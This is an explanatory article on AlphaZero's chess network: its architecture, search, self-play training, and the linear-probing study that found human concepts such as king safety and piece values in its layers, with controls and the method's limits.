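# Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, and teaching its new ideas to grandmasters

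## AlphaZero's network, its search, and the chess ideas used to study it

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. The artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind built it, and it learned each game by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first described it. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the engine (chess-playing program) that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

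Computers had outplayed world champions since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Deep Blue and its successors, including Stockfish, relied on chess knowledge that strong players and programmers had written into them. AlphaZero used none of that knowledge and was trained without human games. Besides the rules, Silver and colleagues list only three pieces of chess knowledge that DeepMind gave it: a grid-shaped input to match the board, the typical number of legal moves (used to scale random noise in training) and a limit on game length.

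Two later studies looked for chess ideas inside the program. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its neural network for ideas that human players use, such as king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

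### Reading chess moves

Chess notation names each square by a letter for its file (column), a to h from White's left, and a number for its rank (row), 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and pawn moves have no piece letter. So Qc1 moves a queen to c1, and d5 moves a pawn to d5. An x marks a capture, + marks a check, and 0-0 means castling on the kingside (files e to h). The queenside is files a to d. When two rooks could reach the same square, an extra letter shows which one moves, so Rad1 moves the rook on the a-file to d1. Commentators add ! to a strong move and ? to a mistake.

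A line in Schut and colleagues' paper begins 37.Qc1 Kg7 38.Re1 Qe5. On move 37, White's queen goes to c1 and Black's king to g7. On move 38, White's rook goes to e1 and Black's queen to e5. Three dots after a move number mean the move is Black's, as in 37...Rb5. Brackets within a line contain an alternative, usually the moves that would follow a different reply.

### From a position to a policy prior and a value

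In their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues illustrate AlphaZero's search with a position from its match against Stockfish. AlphaZero, playing White, must choose its 30th move after Stockfish's 29...Qf8.

The neural network receives the position as a stack of 119 8×8 grids, with one cell per square. Most grids mark where one kind of piece stands. The grid for White's rooks, for instance, has a 1 on every square with a white rook and a 0 everywhere else. Six kinds of piece for two players make 12 grids, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. The program includes these 14 grids for the current position and each of the previous seven, which gives 112. The last 7 record facts that the placement of the pieces doesn't show, such as whose turn it is, who may still castle, and how long the game has gone without a capture or pawn move. When Black is to move, the program turns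 the board around, so the network always receives it from the mover's side. No grid records what a piece is worth or whether a king is safe.

The input then passes through 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers for every square, 8×8×256 = 16,384 in all, and these numbers are the layer's activations. A layer works by convolution: it computes the new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and the squares next to it, with the same weights all over the board. From layer 2 on, each layer adds its result to the activations it received:

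zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ stands for the activations of layer l, gˡ for two convolutions in a row, and ReLU for a step that sets negative numbers to zero. Networks with this kind of addition are called residual networks. The addition lets a simple fact, such as the presence of a pawn on e4, pass almost unchanged from the first layer to the last. Each convolution reaches only one square in every direction, so the activations on g8 cannot depend on a bishop on a2, six squares away along the diagonal, before the fourth layer.

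The two studies number the layers differently. McGrath and colleagues count 20 layers. Schut and colleagues count 19 residual blocks, because the first layer is a plain convolution, and number the small output stages after them from 20 to 24.

Those output stages produce move probabilities and a value. Each of 4,672 conceivable moves gets a probability. That total is 64 starting squares times 73 ways of leaving a square (56 along the lines of a queen, 8 knight jumps, and 9 promotions to something other than a queen). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The result is called the policy prior because it comes before any search. The value is a single number that forecasts the game's result for the side to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. Since it forecasts an average, it amounts to the chance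 of winning minus the chance of losing. A value of 0.2 fits both a position that the player wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws, and a position with 60% wins, 40% losses and no draws.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaZero chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by running many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and plays moves for both sides through positions that earlier simulations have explored, favouring moves with a high policy prior, a good average value so far and few previous visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages of all the moves that led there. The search therefore favours a move less if it keeps leading to bad positions, even if it looked promising at first.

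When the search ends, AlphaZero counts how often it tried each move from the current position, and in a match it plays the move it tried most. For the position after 29...Qf8, Silver and colleagues show the search at intervals from a hundred simulations to a million. AlphaZero explored the pawn move 30.c6 before settling on 30.d5.

Schut and colleagues compare AlphaZero's search to the way people play. A player assesses the position, picks a few "candidate moves" and calculates where each one leads. In AlphaZero, the candidates are the moves with the highest policy prior. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in its match against Stockfish, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero is closer to human play in this respect, although it still examines far more positions than any person can.

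McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network without the search, so their findings concern its first judgement of a position, which can differ from the move it plays after searching. AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together. Schut and colleagues used both the network and the search.

### How self-play trains the network

The network starts with random parameters, so its first policy priors and values are worthless. The program plays games against itself anyway, with a search before each move. For every position it stores the share of visits that the search gave each move, written π, and the final result of the game, z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that its policy prior p and its value v come closer to what the program stored. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, it reduces the quantity

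l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term is the squared error in forecasting the result. The second is smallest when the policy prior equals the visit shares, so it pushes the network to imitate the search. The third, with a small constant c, discourages large parameters.

Even when both players are weak, the rules determine who won, so the value can start to learn which positions tend to come before checkmate. With a slightly better value, the search finds better moves than the policy prior alone would suggest. The policy prior then learns to favour those moves, which gives the next search a better starting point. Repeating this cycle improves both the network and the search.

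In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program made 800 simulations for each move of self-play. It kept the latest million positions, taking at most 30 from a game on average because neighbouring positions are alike, and each training step used 4,096 of them. To vary the games, the program added noise to the policy prior and picked its moves partly by chance for the first 30 plies (a ply is one move by one player). After every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network took over the self-play. The researchers saved these copies, called checkpoints, which let them later examine the network at any stage of its training. The run took a million steps. DeepMind's original AlphaZero had trained for 700,000 steps, in about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

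The training formula has no term for material, the king, or how people play. If the network forms anything like these ideas, they must have helped it predict game results and the outcome of searches.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and only the difference between two ratings counts. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

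E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher about 0.91. Grandmasters must have reached a rating of 2500 at some point.

AlphaZero scored 574.5 points out of 1,000 against Stockfish, or 57%, which by this formula is a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The lead is this small, even though AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, because draws are so common in top-level chess that, as Silver and colleagues remark, they compress the scale. Also measured in Elo, AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 training steps, or four hours.

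### Stockfish 8 and chess ideas as numbers

AlphaZero's value emerges from a mass of parameters without labels. Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of that engine, scored positions in a way that a person can read. Its developers wrote functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which measures one feature of a position s, and gave each a weight. The score was the weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

McGrath and colleagues describe the terms in words. These are the ones that come up most often in the research on AlphaZero:

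| Term | What Stockfish 8 measured |
|---|---|
| Material | The worth of a player's pieces, with piece values that change between the middle game and the endgame |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | The number and type of enemy pieces attacking squares around the king, and the shelter that pawns give it |
| Threats | Dangers to pieces, such as an undefended piece, or a pawn that can safely advance to attack something more valuable |
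| Space | The safe squares available to bishops and knights on the four central files, on the player's own side of the board |

Many players first learn a simpler count of material, which gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Stockfish also had terms for each type of piece, pawn structure, combinations such as a pair of bishops, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting.

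For most terms, the engine calculated each side's score and subtracted one from the other. A fragment of Stockfish code on a University of Vermont page computes mobility for one player, flips the colours on the board, computes it again, and adds the difference to a running total. Engines of this type also keep separate scores for different stages of the game and blend them as pieces leave the board, a method the Chessprogramming wiki lists as "tapered eval". Until version 15.1, Stockfish tied a reported score of +1 to the value of one pawn. In an invented example, White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) but has less mobile pieces (−0.3) and an exposed king (−0.9). The total is −0.2, so Black is slightly better despite being a pawn down.

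Such a sum can be badly wrong when a capture is pending. For example, it still counts Black's queen when White is about to take it. Silver and colleagues note that engine programmers trust the raw score only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, and that Stockfish played out such exchanges before applying the formula.

A program can easily use these functions to grade the king's safety in 100,000 positions, which would be impractical for grandmasters. Researchers can then test whether a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network, predicts the grades. The grades reflect a programmer's simplified version of king safety, which leaves out much of what a grandmaster considers.

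McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. Recent versions no longer have such terms, since the developers removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1. Stockfish 19 relies on a neural network instead. The developers had that network's training positions rescored with a network from Leela, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.

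### Plans, and the two questions

Some of the most useful concepts in chess have no corresponding term in the sum Stockfish uses to score a position. Tactical play consists of forcing moves, such as captures, checks and direct threats, whose outcome a player can calculate. A typical tactic is the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Positional play aims at slower, more lasting gains, such as more space, a sounder pawn structure or a better square for a knight. Prophylaxis means stopping an opponent's plan before it starts. Schut and colleagues give the example of 18.Rad1, a quiet rook move that discourages 18...b5 because White could then reply 19.c5 and, after 19...dxc5, play 20.Nc6. The rook move is useful because of a sequence that may never be played, and a formula that scores one position at a time is poorly suited to expressing that.

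The first question in the research on AlphaZero is whether its network contains human chess ideas at all. Researchers had found human concepts in neural networks before, such as single units in an image classifier that respond to snow, but those networks had learned from data that people produced and often labelled. AlphaZero had no such data. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the first study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) ask whether it had nonetheless learned "anything like a human understanding of chess". If it had not, an explanation of its moves in human terms would be made up afterwards and have little connection to what the network computes.

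The 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues ends with the question "can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?" Schut and colleagues took this up, asking whether AlphaZero's network contains ideas that people lack and whether people could learn them. They call such ideas "machine-unique knowledge". AlphaZero's strength does not guarantee that it has any, because its advantage over people might come entirely from searching thousands of positions each second, which a grandmaster cannot learn to do.

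## Testing AlphaZero's layers for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for human ideas in AlphaZero's network using probing, a method researchers had developed mainly on language networks. Those researchers took the numbers inside a network, called activations, while it processed a sentence, and trained a small separate model to predict something from them, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. If the small model succeeded on new sentences, the activations had to contain information about grammar. In the chess version, the small model predicts a human concept, such as Stockfish 8's king-safety score, from the activations of one layer.

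### Concepts and probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function c that people have written and that turns the network's input, z⁰, into a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

c(z⁰) = 1 if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

A bishop stays on squares of one colour, so a player needs both bishops to attack squares of both colours. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or continuous values, such as Stockfish's mobility score.

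The researchers took the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and added 116 concepts they programmed themselves. The chess journalist Peter Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, lists forks, pins, contested files and many features of the pawn structure among them. (A pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.) Some of the custom concepts can be determined from the rules of chess, such as whether the side to move is in check or could capture the opponent's queen.

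The researchers took positions from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They ran the positions through the network and the concept functions, removed duplicates, and set aside 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for the final test. For the yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the answers were yes. Otherwise, a probe for a rare event could score well by always predicting no. Balancing left some rare concepts with less data, but the smallest training set still had 50,363 positions.

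A probe for a continuous concept is a linear regression, a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations plus a constant:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no concept the probe is a logistic regression, which passes the same sum through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. In both cases the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

average of (g(zᵈ) − c(z⁰))² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

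where zᵈ stands for the activations of layer d. The first term is the squared error. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges the probe for the total size of its weights, and in practice it sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes the probe sparse. With thousands of weights to adjust, an unpenalised probe could fit accidents of its training positions. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, λ, by checking which setting worked best on positions outside the training set. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed throughout, so fitting a probe teaches the network nothing.

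The score for a continuous concept is r², calculated on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average. Suppose four positions have king-safety scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average of 0 every time would give a total of 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Even with an r² of 0.75, the typical error is half the concept's typical distance from its average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that coin-flipping would score 0 and a perfect probe would score 1. On this scale, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

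The probe is kept simple because a large neural network could work out king safety from the board position alone, so its success would be weak evidence about what AlphaZero had learned. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this problem. They gave probes a second task with random labels, which a probe could solve only by memorising, and compared scores on the two tasks. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real task. The gap tended to be smaller for nonlinear probes, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from memorising.

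### Three controls

A probe could compute some concepts directly from the raw board, even though it is only a weighted sum. For example, the beginner's count of material is a weighted sum of the input grids, with 9 for every cell that holds one of the player's queens, −9 for every cell that holds an enemy queen, and so on through the pieces. A good score for material in layer 10 would therefore not show that training had produced anything. To account for this, McGrath and colleagues also fitted every probe to the raw input, which they call layer 0.

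Their second control was the network before any training. Its parameters are random, but its first layer still turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 and combines information from neighbouring squares, and some of those combinations may happen to make a concept easier to predict. Several studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes could extract significant information even from randomised language networks. A good score after training therefore means little unless it is compared with the score before training.

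For the third control, the researchers gave the positions random labels. The probes scored zero in every layer and at every training step, as expected if memorising labels doesn't improve scores on new positions. One small weakness is that the researchers split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. But any benefit from these near-duplicates should also raise the scores for the raw input and the untrained network, so it is unlikely to explain a rise during training.

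*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero on another board game, Hex, used a different control. The researchers moved every cell of the board to a new place, using the same scrambling each time, and fitted a second set of probes to the scrambled boards. Scrambling keeps all the information but destroys the geometry that the network has learned to process. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much the probe's score depends on that learning.

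### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. They plotted all the scores for one concept together in a what-when-where plot, which shows what the network represents, when in training it appears, and where in the network. The table below is an invented example with only a few layers and checkpoints. Each number is an r².

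| Layer | Step 0 | 16k | 64k | 1,000k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw input) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The top row is constant because every checkpoint receives the same board, and the left-hand column shows the untrained network. Together they give the baseline, which is about 0.1 here. The row for layer 10 shows that the concept appeared between 16k and 64k steps. In the last column, which shows where the network computes the concept, layer 5 already has much of it, layer 10 has more, and the last ten layers add nothing.

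If all the numbers were 0.9, including the top row, they would not be evidence that the network had computed the concept, since the probe could read it directly from the board. If the bottom right-hand number were 0.3, the concept would have become harder to read in the late layers of the trained network. The rise in the scores and any later fall therefore matter as well as the highest score.

### What the probes found

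In many of the real plots, the scores are generally low for the raw input and the untrained network. They often stay low in every layer until about 32k steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. After that, they rise steeply over the first layers and typically level off by about layer 10.

Stockfish's total score is one of the concepts that became predictable from AlphaZero's activations during training. McGrath and colleagues report that a weighted sum of the activations explains more than three quarters of the variation in the score (r² above 0.75), with the best result at layer 10 after a million training steps. Stockfish's formula played no part in AlphaZero's training.

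This is less surprising than it may sound, because Stockfish's score and AlphaZero's value both estimate who is winning, and AlphaZero is trained to produce that estimate. Two accurate estimates will often agree even if they are computed differently. Finding narrower concepts is better evidence that the network has formed the parts of a human assessment, and the strongest evidence comes from concepts that don't depend on the weights an engine's programmers chose.

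One of these concepts is whether the opponent threatens mate in one. No input grid records the answer, so a player has to imagine the opponent's possible moves and check whether any would attack the king and leave it no escape. The trained network encodes this concept, and the score rises through all its layers instead of levelling off halfway. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers continue to process threats, and that the network represents some direct consequences of moves the opponent has not yet played.

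The point in training when a concept is clearest also varies between concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, cites the bishop pair as an example from the AlphaZero plots, where it is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

Most scores level off by layer 10, so the second half of the network must be doing something else. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features missing from their list of concepts. They also tried nonnegative matrix factorisation, which needs no such list and breaks activations down into recurring patterns. Some of the patterns made sense to people, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

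#### Concepts that fade or never appear

Two of Stockfish's terms, threats and material imbalance, become harder to recover towards the end of the network. AlphaZero's activations at first matched the threats term more closely as its play improved, and then less closely. Material imbalance is Stockfish's adjustment for which combinations of pieces each side has. Probes can recover it from the early layers, but after about 100,000 training steps it becomes harder to recover from the later layers, and they cannot recover it from the last one.

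Doggers connects the second result with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan compared AlphaZero's games with Stockfish 8's and concluded that the two treat material imbalance differently. The probes point to a corresponding difference inside the network. The network may compute something like Stockfish's term as an early step and then replace it with a better judgement. The probes cannot confirm this, because the score in the last layer would also be low if the information were still there in a more complicated form.

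Several of the pawn concepts can't be read from any layer at any stage. AlphaZero may not use them, or it may encode them in a way that a sparse weighted sum misses. Researchers who applied the method to a similar network could read whether a player had doubled pawns (two on the same file), so it works for at least some facts about pawns.

#### Repeating the experiment

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from a different random starting point and repeated the probing. The second set of plots matched the first, so the pattern was not specific to one training run.

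Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment, because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used the open-source Leela, whose volunteers had trained networks with almost the same design and published checkpoints from different stages of training. They probed 12 checkpoints, layer by layer, for eight yes-or-no concepts and a set of random labels. They describe a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero plots. Leela first came to strongly represent whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. It represented the pawn concepts most strongly in earlier layers.

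This is good evidence that the general result does not depend on DeepMind's program. The replication tested less than the original, though. All eight of its concepts were yes-or-no questions, so it did not test the fading of threats or material imbalance, or the probe for Stockfish's total score. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) also explain that Leela's checkpoints can't be matched directly to AlphaZero's training steps, because the number of games behind each checkpoint varies, so a rise at 32k steps has no exact counterpart in Leela. They had earlier applied the same method to self-taught programs on smaller boards, in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), and published the code.

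Results varied more across layers in a different type of network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer, the design behind most language models, that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used expert-labelled positions to test for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probe accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

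Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a drift towards "alien" representations. A more modest interpretation is that the last layers keep what the network needs to choose a move, which may no longer include general facts about the centre. AlphaZero's plots are also consistent with this interpretation. However, most concepts in AlphaZero stay readable after layer 10 and only some fade, so strong chess networks do not all show a steep late decline.

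### The positions that the probe got most wrong

The best probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 after a million training steps, had an r² of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues calculated its squared error for each test position and examined the worst 0.05%, about 15 positions out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

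Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White's rook can take back. Black is a queen ahead, so Stockfish's formula gives a score of around −9, but the queens will be level again after White's next move. If the probe gives a score near 0, that score is far from the formula's even though it correctly reflects the position.

Stockfish's search plays out the exchange before applying the formula, but AlphaZero has no separate code for this. Its search uses the network to evaluate the position wherever a simulation stops, which may be halfway through an exchange. If the network counted a queen that was about to be captured, the search would average in some very misleading values. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that training therefore favours a network whose initial evaluation already allows for the recapture. This would mean that a small amount of look-ahead is built into the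 network itself.

The direction of the probe's errors supports them. If layer 10 had contained only a count of the pieces on the board, a probe trained to imitate Stockfish should have valued the queen as Stockfish did. Instead, the probe seems to have relied on activations in which the queen had already lost most of its value.

The errors might instead come from the regression. A penalised regression tends to pull extreme predictions towards the average, so the probe might overrate White whenever Black is a queen ahead, whether or not White can take the queen. Players who lose a queen for nothing usually resign, so unfinished exchanges may be among the few positions in a database of human games with a gap that large. Testing the probe on positions in which Black is a queen ahead for good would separate the two explanations. If it scores those correctly and still fails on the exchanges, look-ahead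 is the better explanation.

The mate-in-one result is stronger evidence because it comes from a large test set rather than a dozen positions. It shows only that the network can look one move ahead, which is far less than players mean by calculating a line.

### Limits of linear probes

Stockfish computes its king-safety score from the same board that AlphaZero's network receives, so the raw input already contains everything needed to determine the score. Under the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, no computation on a set of data can increase the information it carries about something else. Layer 10 therefore cannot contain more information about king safety than layer 0, and a rise in r² between them must reflect something other than added information.

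McGrath and colleagues answer with a theory from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message illustrates the idea. It contains the same information as the plain text, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption adds no information in the traditional sense, and yet it makes the information usable. Xu and colleagues measure this by fixing a family V of prediction methods that an observer may use:

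I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the smallest average error, measured as the surprise at the true answer, that the observer can achieve in predicting Y without seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error after seeing X. If the observer can use any method, the formula gives the traditional measure of information, which computation cannot increase. If the observer can use only linear functions, with a fixed allowance for random error, the formula gives the variance of Y multiplied by the best possible r². For a given concept and set of positions, the variance is the same in every layer, so a higher r² means more usable information. On this account, AlphaZero's early layers make information about king safety more usable, as decryption does for the information in a message.

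A linear probe is a sensible choice because each layer of the network also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it. Information that a linear probe can extract is therefore in a form close to what the next layer can use. The match is loose, because a probe can give each activation on the board its own weight, while a convolution applies the same weights to every small patch of the board.

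#### What a low score can hide

The theory also explains why a failed probe proves little. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can carry a great deal of information in a highly nonlinear form, where a linear probe will find hardly any of it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example from research on the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of individual squares from a network trained on Othello games, with errors as low as about 2%, while the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. Later work showed that linear probes could also recover the squares' states once researchers described the board in terms that suited the network. A linear probe can therefore fail because researchers described the right concept in the wrong form, and this may have happened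 with some of the pawn concepts that linear probes failed to find in AlphaZero.

The L1 penalty favours concepts that the network has gathered in one place over concepts spread across the board, so part of the rise with depth may reflect this gathering. For example, a probe could detect a bishop pair in the raw input by adding up the 64 cells of the grid for the player's bishops and checking whether the total is above 1.5. This works except in rare cases, such as two bishops on the same colour after a promotion. But the probe needs 64 equal weights, and the L1 penalty applies to every one. If a later layer stored the answer in a single activation, the probe would need only one weight. Gathering a concept in this way is a real change in how the network represents the position, but a smaller one than discovering the concept.

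Tuning λ offers some protection, since it would favor a weaker penalty over one that did obvious damage, but it doesn't remove the problem. Hammersborg and Strümke, who say they followed the original procedure, chose between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, so their probes were always trained with some penalty.

#### Whose concepts, and which positions?

Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard, though convenient for comparison with earlier analyses of AlphaZero's games. Another engine, or a later version of Stockfish, would give different numbers for king safety. AlphaZero also plays better than Stockfish 8, so a perfect score would not be desirable, and a probe may fall short because the network evaluates the position more accurately than the formula does. The objection is weaker for custom concepts such as check, because whether a king is in check does not depend on the engine.

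Probing with different datasets of positions may also give inconsistent results, as Schut and colleagues warn in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their study. Lomasov and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one type of probe fell from about 84% to 72%. They attribute the drop to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. The probes may also have contributed, because a probe trained on ordinary positions can rely on any feature that usually accompanies an outpost there. AlphaZero's probes were tested only on positions from ordinary human games, so their scores may not carry over to more unusual positions.

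Probing also finds only the concepts that somebody has thought to program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) instead starts by breaking a chess network's computation into separate features. It then examines the squares that activate each feature most strongly, and only afterwards uses a written rule to test what the feature responds to. Three chess players also rated how consistent and complex the features were. People still have to recognise a feature, but they don't have to guess it beforehand.

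#### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Belinkov sees the separate training of the probe and the network as a main limitation of probing. A probe can show that the network's activations correlate with a concept, but not whether the network uses the concept. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that this is a problem in practice by training language networks on examples that all had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks. Similarly, AlphaZero's network might contain information about the bishop pair that a probe can detect, but only as a by-product of other computations, without its moves ever depending on that information.

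McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlation, not causation. Causal methods exist, but they would have required the researchers to assume a diagram of causes inside the network, which could have been wrong. To show that the network uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect on its output, as others have since done with game-playing networks. McGrath and colleagues instead examined how well human concepts predict the value that the network gives a position. This is still a correlation, but it concerns the network's output as well as its inner layers. In these predictions too, mobility and king safety gain most of their weight from about 32,000 training steps onward.

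## The order in which AlphaZero learns to value material, mobility and king safety

In their second experiment, McGrath and colleagues used human concepts to predict the value AlphaZero's network assigned to positions. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training to see when each concept began to matter to the prediction.

### Predicting the value from concept scores

The prediction of the value v has the form

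v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

In this formula, c is the list of a position's concept scores, w is a list of weights, one for each concept, and b is a constant. The product w·c is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1, which is also the last step in the network's own value output. For each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the weights that gave the smallest average error over 100,000 positions. A position's concept scores are the same at every checkpoint, so if a weight grows between two checkpoints, the network must have begun to value positions differently.

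In the simplest version of their method, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value using only how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had already used almost the same method in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* to study changes to the rules of chess, but they predicted the results of AlphaZero's games.

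In an invented example, a checkpoint gives an average value of 0.245 to positions where the player to move is a pawn ahead, and 0.643 to positions where the player is a knight ahead. Undoing the tanh turns these into 0.25 and 0.763. If b is 0, those are the weights of a pawn and a knight, and a knight is worth 0.763 / 0.25 = 3.05 pawns. Suppose a rook's weight is 1.408, or 5.63 pawns. For a player who has given up a knight and a pawn for a rook, the formula then gives

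w·c = 0.25 × (−1) + 0.763 × (−1) + 1.408 × 1 = 0.395

and the predicted value is tanh(0.395) = 0.38, a clear but not decisive advantage.

The tanh matters most for large advantages. If a queen's weight is 2.375, or 9.5 pawns, an extra queen gives a value of 0.98, and a second queen could add at most 0.02. Comparing the values without undoing the tanh would make a queen seem worth only four pawns (0.98 / 0.245).

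Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, found what looks like the same effect. They removed one piece at a time from positions in grandmaster games and recorded how much Stockfish 17's evaluation changed. By this measure a queen was worth only 5.14 pawns. They suspect the cause is Stockfish's newer scale, which reflects the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a player has lost a knight, each further loss of material changes those chances less.

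The table compares their figures with the beginner's count, grandmaster Larry Kaufman's middlegame values, and the values that Tomašev and colleagues derived from AlphaZero's games.

| System | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's count | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, from AlphaZero's results | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
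| Tang and colleagues, by removing pieces | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

### Piece values during training

For the piece counts, McGrath and colleagues used only positions where the two sides had different pieces. They divided every weight by the pawn's weight and averaged the results over three training runs. The piece values came close to the conventional ones by about 128k steps, or 13% of the way through training.

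How much a queen helps a player to win depends mostly on the rules of chess, so any program that forecasts results accurately should rank the pieces in roughly the human order. Tomašev and colleagues' experiments with other rules support this. When they let pawns move sideways and retrained AlphaZero, a knight was worth 1.8 pawns, a rook 2.99 and a queen 5.92, because the pawns themselves had become more useful. This shows that the method doesn't simply return the textbook values for every game. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero and human players seem to have learned the relative values of the pieces independently.

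### Six broader concepts

McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish 8's scores: material, material imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. These scores have very different ranges, so the researchers divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Each weight is how much the prediction rises, before the tanh is applied, when that score increases by one standard deviation and the other five stay the same.

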